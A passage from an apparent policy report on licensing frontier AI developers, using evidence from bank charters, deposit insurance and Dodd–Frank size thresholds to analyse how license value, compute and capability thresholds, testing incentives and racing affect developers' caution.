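The gain from cutting corners could grow even faster, particularly if models speed up AI research, so that a month's lead on one model becomes a longer lead on the next. Suppose that with each generation the license value doubles and the gain triples, while the risk of revocation stays at 10%. Over four generations, the expected loss would be $4.5 billion, $9 billion, $18 billion and $36 billion, and the gain would be $2 billion, $6 billion, $18 billion and $54 billion. The developer would be cautious in the first two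 generations, indifferent in the third and careless in the fourth. If instead the license value tripled and the gain doubled, the developer would become more cautious with each generation.

Officials could respond to a faster-growing gain by inspecting more capable developers more closely. In this example, *p* would have to rise by half with each generation, from 4.4% now to 15% in three generations. That may be hard if more capable models are also harder to test and if the government relies on them more. After eight generations, the gain would exceed the license's whole value, and even the certainty of losing it would not deter the developer. Officials would then have to rely on their power to refuse permission in advance.

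## What licensed banks show about risk-taking

Most of the evidence on whether a valuable license makes a company careful comes from American banks. Thousands of them have held licenses, many have failed, and they publish their accounts, so economists can compare banks that had more to lose with banks that had less. The banks with more to lose have usually taken somewhat less risk. Economists have more trouble telling how much of that caution comes from the license, because the government also insures the banks' depositors and examines their books.

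### The license and the guarantee behind it

*Skinny Charters* (Zaring, 2025) describes a bank charter as a license to engage in the business of banking. To get one in the United States, a bank's founders must put in enough capital and tell officials who will own and run the bank, how it will make money and how it will control its risks. A bank that wants insured deposits also needs approval from the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). After it opens, the bank must keep its capital above a minimum and let in examiners, who grade it from 1 to 5 on factors such as its management and the quality of its loans. Since 1991 the law has required regulators to step in earlier, with penalties that become tougher as a bank's capital falls.

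Scholars disagree about what such licenses are for. Zaring describes a public-interest view, in which officials use them to keep unqualified firms out, and a more cynical view, in which licenses only restrict competition and let their holders overcharge the public. The argument from license value holds only if the cynical view is at least partly right, because a license that every competent firm can get is not worth much.

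The moral hazard comes from deposit insurance. Suppose a bank makes $100 of loans with $95 of deposits and $5 of its owners' money, and there is a 10% chance that the loans will return only $50. Uninsured depositors would lose $45 if that happened, so they would demand about $5 of extra interest. Insured depositors have no reason to ask for it. The owners keep that $5, which is as much as they put in, and the insurer bears the possible $45 loss. The insurer could recover the money by charging risky banks a higher premium, but for about sixty years American banks all paid the same rate.

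How far banks give in to this temptation is uncertain. Early in the twentieth century, some American states insured deposits at certain banks but not at their competitors. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Stealing Deposits*, depositors watched the uninsured banks closely but seemed to ignore the condition of the insured ones, which lent more, kept smaller reserves and drew deposits away from their rivals. However, a study of the years 1994 to 2015, described in Axios' *Deposit insurance isn't the moral hazard you think it is* (2023), found that banks that relied more on insured deposits generally took less risk, or about the same. Tighter regulation may explain the difference between the two periods, but cautious banks may also simply prefer insured deposits.

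Deposit insurance can make a single bank more reckless, but it can also make the banking system less prone to panic, because insured depositors don't rush to withdraw their money at the first rumor of trouble. This second effect has no obvious equivalent in AI, but it matters in banking, where *Why Financial Crises Recur* (Gorton and Zhang, 2025) credits the federal insurance that Congress created in 1933 with decades of stability.

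### Banks with more to lose

Deposit insurance may tempt banks to gamble, yet American banks behaved fairly well under it for almost fifty years before they began to fail in the 1980s at a rate of nearly 100 a year. Keeley (1990), in *Deposit Insurance, Risk, and Market Power in Banking*, proposed that their charters had been valuable enough to restrain them until competition reduced that value. Before the 1970s, a bank holding company (a company that owns banks) could not in practice buy a bank in another state, about two-thirds of the states restricted branches within their borders, and federal rules capped the interest that banks could pay depositors. Most of these protections from competition were gone by the early 1990s, and money market funds were competing for the same savings.

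Keeley tested the idea using data on 85 large bank holding companies from 1970 to 1986. Companies that investors valued more highly, relative to the assets on their books, held more capital and paid lower interest on large uninsured certificates of deposit. Buyers of those certificates could lose money if a bank failed, so the lower rates suggest that they thought these banks were safer. But share prices also fall when investors see trouble coming, so some of the link may come from risk lowering charter value.

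Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1996), in *Banks with Something to Lose*, tried to deal with that problem by measuring each bank's franchise value at the start of a year and its risk over the year that followed. They had 938 yearly observations of more than 100 bank holding companies from 1986 to 1994. Their measure of franchise value starts from the ratio

*Q* = (*E* + *L*)/(*A* − *G*)

where *E* is the market value of the company's shares, *L* is its liabilities, *A* is its assets on the books, and *G* is goodwill, the premium it paid over book value in earlier purchases. If investors value the whole company at $520 million and its assets would cost $500 million to replace, *Q* is 1.04 and the franchise is worth 4% of assets. For risk, they used the volatility of weekly share returns, which should reflect bad loans, thin capital and risky trading alike.

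Each extra percentage point of franchise value was associated with about 3.6% less volatility. A bank whose franchise was worth 5% of its assets was therefore about 18% less risky than a similar bank whose franchise was worth nothing. Good management alone could produce this pattern, since it raises profits and lowers risk, so Demsetz and colleagues also compared each company with itself in other years. In that comparison, the effect shrank to 2.9% per point.

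The safer banks held more capital and spread their lending across more types of loan. They did not lend less or avoid commercial loans, which are riskier than mortgages. If AI developers responded the same way, a valuable license would lead them to spend more on safeguards while still building equally dangerous systems.

Demsetz and colleagues found that banks with higher franchise value took less of the risks that banks share, such as a jump in interest rates. The reduction was about the same as for risks peculiar to one bank, even though banks might worry less about shared risks because the government is more likely to rescue many banks than one, a problem that Acharya and Yorulmazer studied. This is mildly encouraging for anyone who fears that AI developers would all become careless together, although it could also mean that banks find shared risks easier to cut.

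These estimates come from firms with rather small franchises, worth 2% of assets on average and just over 20% at most. Investors probably value the leading AI startups much further above the cost of replacing their assets, and nobody knows whether the relationship holds at such high valuations. Demsetz and colleagues expected it to weaken, because a bank that is already very unlikely to fail gains little from becoming safer.

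Managers may be more cautious than owners, because shareholders can spread their money over many companies while a manager's job depends on one. Demsetz, Saidenberg and Strahan (1997), in *Agency Problems and Risk Taking at Banks*, argue that this caution can also offset moral hazard. They found that franchise value still mattered when they accounted for managers' shareholdings.

The effect has varied over time. Furlong and Kwan (2005), in *Market-to-Book, Charter Value, and Bank Risk-Taking*, studied American banks from 1986 to 2003 and found that charter value clearly restrained their risk-taking in the early years, when it was low on average, but did so less later, when it was much higher. They attribute this to banks holding more capital and to closer monitoring by supervisors and investors, which left less excess risk for the fear of losing a charter to prevent. If they are right, license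 value would matter most for AI developers while other controls are weak, which is roughly the situation under a new regulator.

### Towns with 6,000 people

All of these comparisons share a weakness, because banks did not get their franchise value at random. A rule from the late nineteenth century came close to assigning it that way. Anyone opening a national bank in a town with more than 6,000 people had to raise $100,000, twice as much as in a smaller town. The population figure came from the census, taken every ten years, and banks that were already open did not have to raise more when their town passed 6,000. When a town grew from 5,900 to 6,100 people, its existing banks therefore gained some protection from new rivals, while the rules for those banks stayed the same.

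Carlson, Correia and Luck (2022), in *The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability*, collected the balance sheets of all national banks from 1867 to 1904 and compared towns just above and just below the population threshold. Over the ten years after a census, towns just above it gained about 0.25 fewer banks on average, a large difference given that most of these towns had only one or two banks. Lending by existing banks above the threshold also grew 12 to 15 percentage points less over the decade, compared with average growth of 27%.

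The protected banks were also 7 to 9 percentage points less likely to fail over the decade, although only 4% of all banks in the sample failed. Both figures can be right only if banks in towns just below the line failed at about twice the average rate or more, and those just above it hardly failed at all. A 2019 draft by Carlson and colleagues put the gap at about 5 points, so its size depends on the method used.

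Calef, Chzhen and colleagues (2023), in *A Comment on "The Effects of Banking Competition on Growth and Financial Stability"*, reran the analysis and reproduced nearly all of the results, including the one on failures. However, when they dropped the most extreme 1% of observations at each end, the estimated effect on lending fell by roughly half and was no longer statistically significant. Extreme values are less of a concern for the result on failures, since a bank either failed or it didn't.

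The banks in this study had no deposit insurance and no central bank to rescue them, so competition seems to make banks take more risk even when their creditors could lose everything. The study is more relevant to AI developers than most work on modern banks, because nobody insures the people who lend to AI developers either.

The protected banks may have been careful because their charters were worth more, which is how Carlson and colleagues interpret the failure rates. But they may also have had less need to expand to deter newcomers. Lending slowed soon after the census, before many rivals could have arrived, and even in towns where no new bank opened. The threat of entry was apparently enough to change what existing banks did. If the same is true in AI, a license that is expensive to get could make the companies that already have one more cautious, but only to the extent that they worry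 about newcomers rather than each other.

The protection also hurt the local economy. Ten years later, farm output per person in the counties around the protected towns was $15 to $18 lower, against an average of about $60, according to the 2019 draft. Calef and colleagues found that some of the estimates for the local economy were also sensitive to extreme values, so the true loss may be smaller. Still, a license that makes firms safer by limiting competition will probably also make their product scarcer.

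### How profits can encourage risk

John Boyd and Gianni De Nicoló argued in 2005 that economists had overlooked how borrowers respond to interest rates. A bank with little competition charges more for its loans. A business that pays 12% interest instead of 5% needs a bigger payoff, so it chooses riskier ventures, and the bank loses money when these fail. By this argument, more market power would make banks less safe. In 2010, David Martinez-Miera and Rafael Repullo combined this argument with the one about charter value and found that bank risk could first fall and then rise as competition increases.

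The evidence on which effect is larger is mixed. Gabriel Jiménez, Jose Lopez and Jesús Saurina tested both effects on Spanish banks in a 2013 paper. When they measured competition by how much of the market a few banks controlled, they found support for the curved relationship. When they measured how far each bank could price its loans above cost, they found that banks with more pricing power tended to be safer, as Keeley would expect, but they did not find the same for power over depositors. Li and Song (2023), in *Deposit Market Power and Bank Risk-Taking*, did find that US banks with more power over their depositors made much safer loans and lost less in recessions.

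Taken together, studies of bank competition suggest that it has very little effect on financial stability. *Another Look at "Bank Competition and Financial Stability: Much Ado about Nothing?"* (Bandaranayake, Das and Reed, 2020) repeated an earlier meta-analysis, which pooled the estimates of many papers, and confirmed that the effect is negligible. It found the same in 35 studies that the earlier analysis had left out. Strong effects in opposite directions could still average out to nearly zero, and competition is only one influence on the value of a license. But the finding is a good reason to doubt that a government could make AI developers much safer just by protecting them from rivals.

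Boyd and De Nicoló's argument itself probably matters little for AI, because it depends on banks losing money when their borrowers fail. An AI developer's customers mostly pay as they go.

Natalya Martynova, Lev Ratnovski and Razvan Vlahu found a different problem, and this one could apply to AI. They wanted to explain why some very profitable banks made such large bets before the 2008 crisis. In their model, a bank with a profitable main business can borrow more, because it can repay lenders from those profits even if a bet goes wrong. Suppose a bet loses 10% when it fails, and lenders will finance it only if the bank's main business can cover the loss. A bank that earns $1 billion a year can then bet $10 billion, and a bank that earns $3 billion can bet $30 billion. The more profitable bank has more to lose, but it can also make much larger bets.

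An AI developer could use a profitable license in the same way. The revenue that makes the license worth keeping would also help the developer raise money for a larger training run. If larger runs produce more dangerous models, the license would make the developer more cautious but also increase the harm its models could do.

There is also a problem with how economists measure franchise value. They usually infer it from share prices, but a bank's shares can be expensive because its business is good or because investors expect taxpayers to pay for its losses. Atkeson, d'Avernas and colleagues (2018), in *Government Guarantees and the Valuation of American Banks*, tried to separate the two. They write the ratio of the market value of a bank's shares to their book value as

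market-to-book = 1 + franchise value + value of guarantees

with both terms on the right as multiples of book value. For 1996 to 2007 their model gives a ratio of 2.24, close to the actual average of 2.12. Only 0.34 of that is franchise value, while guarantees account for 0.91, almost three times as much.

They also estimate the share price of an imaginary bank that has no franchise, holds ordinary corporate bonds, and finances 90% of its assets with guaranteed debt. Its shares would sell for twice their book value, but for little more than book value if regulators limited the debt to 85%. A high share price can therefore make a bank look as if it has a lot to lose, even when the price reflects a guarantee that makes taxpayers bear the losses.

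This does not overturn the earlier results. Atkeson and colleagues found that guarantees added little to bank values between 1970 and 1985, which covers nearly all of Keeley's sample. Guarantees are worth most to risky banks, so they would tend to make those banks look valuable and hide some of the restraint that Demsetz and colleagues were looking for. Guarantees may also partly explain why, as Furlong and Kwan saw, charter values lost their effect on banks in the 1990s, since much of the increase in those values came from guarantees.

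### What examiners add

Banks that fear losing their charters also have examiners looking at their loans, so the examiners' effect on risk-taking is easily mistaken for the charter's. The best evidence on examiners alone comes from 1983, when the regional authority that supervised savings and loan associations (banks that mainly make home loans, also called thrifts) in several southern states moved from Little Rock to Dallas, and most of its supervisory staff quit rather than move. In a 2021 paper, John Kandrac and Bernd Schlusche compared the thrifts that had lost their examiners with thrifts elsewhere. The less supervised thrifts grew faster, took more risk, and failed more often and at greater cost.

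Thrifts across the country had the same insurance at the time, and many had lost much of their franchise value, a loss that Demsetz and colleagues blame for the thrift crisis. The thrifts that lost their examiners still did worse than the others. Examiners therefore seem to matter a good deal when a license is no longer worth much and the fear of losing it does the least to discourage risk-taking.

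Closer supervision also seems to help healthier banks. Federal Reserve supervisors spend extra time on the largest banks in each of its districts, so a bank that ranks near the top of its district may get more attention than a bank of the same size in another district. In a 2020 paper, Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found that banks that got more attention because of their rank had safer loans and less volatile results than similar banks, and grew as fast and earned as much.

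Hellmann and colleagues showed how costly rules can backfire by reducing the value of a bank's franchise. Bisetti (2019), in *The Value of Regulators as Monitors*, found that supervision can increase that value. When the Federal Reserve unexpectedly reduced its monitoring of small banks, their market-to-book ratio fell by 7%. Shareholders lost some free monitoring of their managers, so the banks spent more on internal checks and the managers took more for themselves. If the same were true of AI developers, a competent inspector could make a license more valuable to investors, who may know little about the company's inner workings.

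Supervisors are of limited use if they don't insist that banks fix problems. Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023 after putting much of its depositors' money into long-term bonds that lost value as interest rates rose. In a review the next month, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first, but it also found that supervisors had not understood how vulnerable the fast-growing bank had become and had not forced it to fix the weaknesses they did find. When it failed, the bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks.

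Its depositors didn't restrain it either, although more than 90% of their money was uninsured. They rushed to withdraw it in March, and the government then protected their deposits anyway. As Gorton and Zhang note, the run set off a panic that brought three of the four largest bank failures in American history.

The San Francisco Fed's *Bank Franchise as a Stabilizing Force* suggests that a bank's franchise value, meaning the value of its future profits, could offset losses on its bonds and discourage it from taking risks. However, DeMarzo, Krishnamurthy and Nagel (2024), in *Interest Rate Risk in Banking*, find that franchise values fall when interest rates rise, so a bank loses on its bonds and its franchise at the same time. Similarly, if a rival released a far better model, an AI developer's license would lose value just as the developer came under pressure to rush out its own model.

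### From banks to AI developers

Banks mostly lose their licenses by running out of money, so the studies show that firms try to avoid losses that threaten their future profits. The studies are weaker evidence on whether a firm would fear losing its license for skipping a safety test, since an AI developer could skip many tests and still have plenty of money.

Officials can also measure a bank's losses in dollars. They can order a bank to raise more capital when its capital falls below a fixed percentage of its assets, and both sides can check the figure. No such figure exists for the chance that a model will help someone make a biological weapon. An AI regulator could check whether a developer had run certain tests or secured its servers, but that is closer to checking a bank's procedures than its balance sheet, and a developer might do well on these checks and still be dangerous.

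The effect of a license on failures would also be harder to detect in AI than in banking. Carlson and colleagues had more than 1,100 observations of banks close to the 6,000 line, and enough of those banks failed for a difference to show. Only a handful of companies build frontier AI. Suppose there are five, and each has a 1% chance of causing a disaster in any year. The chance of a decade without a disaster is about 61%. If licensing halved the annual risk, that chance would rise to about 78%. A decade without a disaster is likely in both cases, so officials could learn very little from one about whether the license had worked.

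A bank's capital gives its owners something to lose, and it also pays for losses before anyone else has to. An AI developer's capital would do the second job badly, because money can repay a depositor in full but can't undo an epidemic or bring an escaped model back under control. So the precautions a license requires probably matter more in AI than the amount of capital the developer holds.

AI developers do not have insured creditors, so in one respect they should be more careful than banks. Their lenders and shareholders can lose everything, which gives them a reason to ask about the risks. But investors worry about their own money rather than harm to outsiders, so the moral hazard remains, and no insurer collects a premium for it.

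A guarantee could also develop without any law. If a government came to depend so heavily on a developer's models that investors expected a rescue, that expectation would raise the company's market value, as it did for banks before 2008. The hope of being first to build something much more powerful could raise it too. Both make a company more willing to take risks, so officials who saw a high share price, or a high price in its last funding round, might wrongly conclude that the company had enough to lose to be careful without close supervision.

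Competitors without a license can also reduce the value of having one. In 2007, Walmart gave up trying to open a bank after fierce opposition from the banking industry, but it went on to offer financial services in its stores and now has 18.7% of the consumer checking market, according to Zaring. An AI license would lose value in the same way if customers could switch to capable models from developers that did not need one, such as models anyone can download. Licensed developers would then have less to lose, and their unlicensed competitors would still have no license at stake.

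## How developers respond to the threshold at which a license applies

Some of a licensed developer's unlicensed competitors may have chosen to stay below the threshold for a license. New duties begin once a measure such as a model's training compute passes a set level, so a developer near that level has to decide whether crossing it is worth taking on those duties. If it stays below, it may build a less dangerous system, or it may build an equally dangerous one in a way that keeps the measure low. Officials who see only that measure can't tell which has happened.

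### When stopping short is profitable

Suppose a law requires a license for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and that the license costs a developer $1 billion in tests, security and delay. Without the law, the developer would earn its highest profit, $5 billion, from a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 operations. Its profit in billions is

5 − 10(*c* − 1.2)²

where *c* is the training compute in units of 10^26. A model that stops exactly at the threshold earns $4.6 billion. Stopping there costs the developer $0.4 billion and saves it $1 billion, so it stops.

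If the duties instead increased gradually, costing $10 million for every 1% by which the model exceeds the threshold, the full $1 billion would apply only at twice the threshold.

| Training operations | Profit before license costs ($ million) | Profit after a $1 billion jump | Profit after a gradual increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 × 10^26 | 4,600 | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 1.15 × 10^26 | 4,975 | 3,975 | 4,825 |
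| 1.20 × 10^26 | 5,000 | 4,000 | 4,800 |

Under the gradual schedule, the developer earns the most by training a model with 1.15 × 10^26 operations and paying $150 million for precautions. It makes its model slightly smaller than it would have liked, but it no longer gains by stopping at the threshold.

With the sharp jump, every developer whose preferred model is up to about 32% above the threshold stops at the threshold, and those with larger plans pay for the license. *Watch what they do, not what they say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2021) finds the same pattern in a model of banks, where a bank just above a regulatory limit shrinks to get below it but a much larger bank does not. Under the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, the leading AI developers are like the much larger banks. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023,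 already qualifies for the EU's stricter duties. Stopping at the threshold is therefore an option mainly for companies behind the leaders, unless lawmakers keep raising the threshold until it is close to the leaders' next models.

With a gradual schedule, officials get some precautions from companies that would have avoided the license, but fewer from companies that would have paid for it. A developer that wants to train with 1.5 × 10^26 operations would pay the full $1 billion under the sharp jump, because stopping at the threshold would cost it $2.5 billion in profit. Under the gradual schedule, it would pay only $450 million.

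### Banks near $10 billion and $50 billion

The Dodd–Frank Act of 2010 created jumps like this for American banks. A bank with more than $10 billion in assets faced examinations by a new consumer protection agency, a cap on the fees it charged merchants for debit card payments, and yearly stress tests of how it would cope with a bad economy. Above $50 billion, it also faced stricter rules on capital and liquidity. These banks already had licenses, so their behavior shows how firms respond to a jump in duties but not how they respond to needing a license.

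Bouwman, Hu and Johnson (2018), in *Differential bank behaviors around the Dodd–Frank Act size thresholds*, found that investors expected the act to cost banks more if they were above its size thresholds. Banks just below the thresholds increased their assets and loans more slowly.

Liberty Street Economics' *Fear of $10 Billion* (2016), a post on the New York Fed's research blog, measures the avoidance among banks with between $9 billion and $11 billion in assets, counting each bank once per quarter. The share of these observations below $10 billion rose from 48% in the five years or so before the act to 77% afterwards. The same comparison showed no such change for banks between $7 billion and $9 billion, or between $11 billion and $13 billion. Among observations just below the limit, the share in which the bank spent the next four quarters above it fell from 15% to 7%. Too few banks were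 near $50 billion for the post to find a pattern there, though Alvero and colleagues did find banks gathering below that limit.

The costs that led banks to stay below the limits seem to have been small. Alvero and colleagues inferred them from how many banks clustered below each limit, and estimated that crossing $10 billion cost a bank 0.41% of its yearly profits and crossing $50 billion another 0.11%. For a bank with $50 billion in assets, the total was $4.16 million a year, far less than banks' own estimates would suggest. A license for frontier AI could easily cost a larger share of profits. But a developer that stays below the threshold gives up more than a bank does, because its customers may leave for a better model.

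Most banks delay crossing the limit rather than stay below it permanently. Ballew, Iselin and Nicoletti (2021), in *Accounting-based thresholds and growth decisions in the banking industry*, report that of 93 banks that had reached $8 billion at some point before 2015, only three were still below $10 billion at the end of 2016. This is consistent with the low crossing rate reported on the New York Fed's blog, since a bank that waits two years before crossing appears in eight quarterly observations. Banks grew less as they approached the limit, mainly by taking in deposits more slowly, and then grew quickly as they crossed it, mainly by buying other banks that were larger and riskier than usual. Researchers at the Kansas City Fed likewise concluded that fixed limits probably encourage banks to merge into larger and more complex firms.

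An AI developer might also wait below the threshold and then cross it by a wide margin, because a license that costs the same for every model above the threshold is better value for a much larger one. That would be worrying if, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, safety depends on avoiding large jumps in capability.

It is also unclear whether the banks became safer while they waited. Bouwman and colleagues found that banks just below the limits charged higher rates on commercial loans. *Reforming Obama-Era Financial Regulation* (Gelinas, 2017) mentions one possible reason, which is that their loans were riskier. But Ballew and colleagues found no difference in rates on two other measures, and concluded that the banks had slowed the growth of their investments instead of their lending. The New York Fed's researchers point out that slower growth may be useful in itself, since the failure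 of a very large bank does more damage. The same could be true of AI if a smaller training run produced a less dangerous model.

### Replacing one jump with several

Regulators later replaced the $50 billion limit with a framework, in effect from 2020, that spread the duties over limits at $100 billion, $250 billion and $700 billion. The Cleveland Fed's *The Effect of Size Thresholds on Large Banks under the 2019 Tailoring Framework* (2026) found that before the change, about three-quarters of observations of bank size between $40 billion and $60 billion were below $50 billion. Afterwards fewer were, and banks grew past $50 billion about twice as often.

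Banks then began to cluster below $100 billion and, to a lesser extent, below $250 billion, which fits the size of each step. At $100 billion a bank faces supervisory stress tests and liquidity rules for the first time, while at $250 billion existing requirements mostly become stricter or more frequent. This is the best evidence that smaller steps cause less avoidance, but it is limited. Regulators removed the $50 billion limit instead of softening it, and only a handful of banks were near the higher ones. Banks also grew because of inflation and pandemic-era deposits, which made them more likely to cross any limit.

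An AI law could start with registration, add incident reports and security requirements as models become more capable, and require permission only for the most capable. The last step would still be a jump, because a developer either needs permission or doesn't, but it would be smaller if the developer had already secured its servers and hired testers to meet the earlier requirements. Such a law would cover more companies than licensing alone, so a new agency might have to spend much of its time on developers that pose little risk.

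### Training compute as the trigger

*Over the Line*, a Congressional Research Service report, calls asset limits in banking objective and transparent, but warns that a single yes-or-no test can create "cliff" effects. A compute threshold has the same problem but also the same strengths, since officials can check a developer's figures against the chips it used.

A model can come under the EU's stricter duties by reaching the figure of 10^25 operations, but the European Commission can also classify it based on test results or by its own decision. Caputo still expects the figure to matter more than its legal status suggests, because it gives officials a definite cutoff.

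The danger of a model at the licensing threshold changes as training methods improve. If the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halved each year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 in two years and 5 × 10^25 in three. A law that requires a license above 10^26 operations would then no longer cover an equally capable model. Officials would have to lower the threshold to keep covering such models, but the FRONTIER Act would not let them.

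As chips get cheaper, more companies each year can afford 10^26 operations, including companies whose models are well behind the frontier. Critics raised this problem with SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and its sponsors responded by adding a condition that the training compute cost at least $100 million. A fixed threshold can therefore miss some dangerous models and cover many harmless ones.

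Developers also make models more capable with computation that the threshold may not count. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) explains that when lawmakers first proposed these thresholds, about 99% of training compute went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, industry observers estimated that training after pretraining used 10–20% of the total, and they expected that share to rise. A law can count this later training, as the FRONTIER Act does with fine-tuning, but a model can also improve by using more computation each time it answers a question. OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024, does better on many tasks when it has longer to work on them.

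Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and then lets it use a hundred times as much computation to answer each question. The model might match one that took far more than 10^26 operations to train, but its training computation would still be 10% below the threshold. Small models can also be surprisingly capable without this extra computation. The smaller version of o1 did better at coding and mathematics than many frontier models, although training it almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations.

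Even the figure for training computation is open to argument. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether it should include the computation used to generate training data, and whether a section of training repeated after a run fails should count twice. They also ask what happens if a licensed model discovers how to train its successor with less computation. A developer near the threshold has reason to prefer the answers that give the lowest figure. To challenge that figure, officials would have to investigate the developer's training methods, which might not make anyone safer.

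A compute threshold also gives companies an extra reason to develop methods it doesn't cover, which would make the threshold obsolete sooner. This effect is probably modest, because computation is expensive and developers already want to use less of it.

### Ability and spending as triggers

A capability threshold is harder to avoid without lowering risk. Suppose a license is required for any model that can give substantial help in making a biological weapon. A developer might avoid needing the license by leaving dangerous biological data out of the model's training. If the model really lacks the ability as a result, the threshold has reduced the risk without officials having to refuse a license.

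Dangerous abilities are difficult to measure. They may appear during training, when they are hardest to assess, so a license to train would have to depend on a forecast of them. Experts also disagree about which test results should cause alarm. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that lawmakers should make a regulation's coverage depend on questions that the regulation is supposed to help answer.

They would base the threshold on the company instead. Their example covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Officials can track spending more easily than the details of training, and a company could hardly stay at the frontier while spending less. Regulating the whole company can also cover dangers that don't depend on any single model, such as a stolen training method or an employee who sabotages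 the safety systems.

A company-wide trigger gives developers little reward for choosing a safer model, since their spending stays above $1 billion either way. Such a trigger also misses small companies. Ball and Ramakrishnan acknowledge that their approach might be inadequate if models well behind the frontier could help people make weapons, and say they have no very good answer to that problem.

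One compromise is for the license to cover all of a company's activities once it has trained a single model above a compute threshold. The company would then gain nothing by keeping its next model just below the threshold. But a company that had not yet trained such a model would have a stronger reason to stay below the threshold, because its first model above it would bring every duty at once.

### Splitting a project

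A developer could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its research among several companies. Banks gain little from this at the $10 billion limit because a holding company can't escape the requirements by dividing its business among smaller banks, as Ballew and colleagues note. Courts and regulators in other fields can also treat companies under common control as one. Ball and Ramakrishnan think attempts to evade the law this way would be obvious because there are so few companies at the frontier.

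It is harder to stop work from moving to a company that is truly separate. In 2013 and 2014, American regulators told large banks to be more careful about lending to companies already heavily in debt. Gelinas describes research by Sooji Kim, Matthew Plosser and João Santos, who found that the large banks reduced these loans from $25.1 billion to $19.4 billion a month. Lenders outside the rules increased theirs from $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion, replacing less than a quarter of the reduction. But these lenders borrowed more from banks to do it, so some of the risk returned to the banks. A licensed AI developer could similarly supply money or computing power to an unlicensed partner. The total risk might still fall, though by less than the licensed developer's own figures would show.

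A developer might also replace one large model with many smaller ones that work together, each below the compute threshold. This would lower the risk only if the group were less capable than the large model, and Ball and Ramakrishnan see no reason to assume that it would be.

### Using a model in-house and finishing early

If a license is required only at release, a developer can avoid it by keeping its model in-house. It gives up sales but can still use the model for research or, in one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, to make money on financial markets. As models get better at AI research, a developer gains more from using them in-house and so loses less by postponing its application for a license.

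Keeping a model in-house prevents members of the public from asking it for help with a weapon. But someone could still steal it, or it could escape the developer's control, and fewer outsiders could notice a problem. A license that covers training and internal use would address these risks only if officials could find out about such models.

A law that exempts existing models gives developers a reason to finish new models before it takes effect. Suppose the exemption saves a developer $1 billion, and finishing in time means skipping two months of tests. The law might then lead the developer to release a less carefully tested model. Lawmakers can weaken this incentive by requiring older models to qualify for a license after a fixed period, which makes the saving temporary. Developers may also speed up before anyone knows what the rules will be, which is a broader problem of regulatory risk.

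### Testing less

A capability threshold can discourage a developer from finding out what its model can do. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that its new model has an ability that requires a license. Testing for the ability would cost $20 million. If the test found it, the developer could add safeguards that would reduce its own expected losses by $500 million.

Without a licensing law, the test is worth 30% of $500 million, or $150 million, so the developer runs it and gains $130 million on average after paying the test's $20 million cost. If finding the ability also means paying $1 billion for a license, the test has a 30% chance of leading to a net loss of $500 million, and the developer is on average $170 million better off not testing. It then releases the model without the safeguards, which makes the model more dangerous than it would have been without the law, and officials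 record one fewer model that needs a license.

Ball and Ramakrishnan consider this incentive not to look for dangerous abilities especially harmful because the public depends on developers for much of what it knows about the risks. This is one reason they favor regulating companies instead of models with dangerous abilities. If a company has to pay for the same precautions whatever its tests find, it no longer saves money by not testing.

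Officials could also require a license for any model that its developer has not tested. In the example, skipping the test would then cost the developer $1 billion for certain, so it would test. But the developer would save $1 billion if the test showed that the model lacks the ability, which gives it a reason to test halfheartedly or understate the model's ability. If there is a 25% chance that someone exposes an understated result, the penalty has to be more than $4 billion to outweigh the saving.

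Better reporting rules can make exposure more likely, so a smaller penalty is enough. Officials could require developers to report every test they start, including those they abandon, and to keep records that an assessor can inspect. The assessor could also choose some of the tests and repeat others. After release, customers and independent researchers may discover abilities that the developer missed, so the developer should have to report those too.

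Developers may resist outside checks even when the cost is modest. American banks with more than $500 million in assets must have an audit, and Vijayaraghavan and Wu (2021) found that banks near that size slow their growth, apparently to avoid the requirement. Banks that paid more to borrow slowed their growth less, which suggests they expected an audit to reassure lenders. AI developers might likewise accept outside tests more readily if customers or insurers rewarded them for good results.

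Penalties for understated results also have to allow for honest mistakes. A competent developer can miss an ability because the tests are still poor, and officials may find it hard to prove that the omission was deliberate. If a developer that reports a late discovery is punished as heavily as one caught hiding it, developers have little reason to come forward. Officials could instead let a developer that reports promptly keep selling the model while it applies for a license, provided the new ability isn't too dangerous, and reserve the heaviest penalties for missing records and concealed results.

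## How licensing changes the race between developers

A developer that promptly reports a dangerous ability may have to hold its model back for months, and how much it loses by waiting depends on its rivals. Frontier AI developers are in a race where arriving first brings a prize, so each gains from speed. Licensing can slow this race or speed it up. If it keeps some companies out, the others have fewer rivals and higher profits, so they can spend longer on safety. But a scarce license is also a prize, which gives developers another reason to hurry.

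Suppose officials will issue only a few licenses, to the first developers that qualify. If a license is worth $45 billion, and finishing a month sooner raises a developer's chance of getting one by 4 percentage points, that month is worth $1.8 billion. The developer would skip a month of tests unless the tests saved it more than $1.8 billion. Officials could avoid this by licensing every developer that qualifies, but then only the cost of qualifying would limit the number of rivals.

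### Why competing developers hurry

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that divide their computing power between making AI more capable, safety research and serving customers. It covers the period from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. A catastrophe at any of the companies ruins all three. Delay lets the companies learn more about safety before their AI becomes dangerous, but it also means they run dangerous AI for more months. In Gan's scenario the added safety knowledge usually outweighs the longer exposure, so delay lowers the risk.

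Finishing first helps a company win the market but does not guarantee it. Each month of lead multiplies its odds of winning against a rival by *e*^*κ*, so with *κ* at 0.075, a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5. The winner gets a prize worth *Π*, and every company that survives, including the winner, also keeps a business worth *B*. In the scenario, *Π* is three times *B*.

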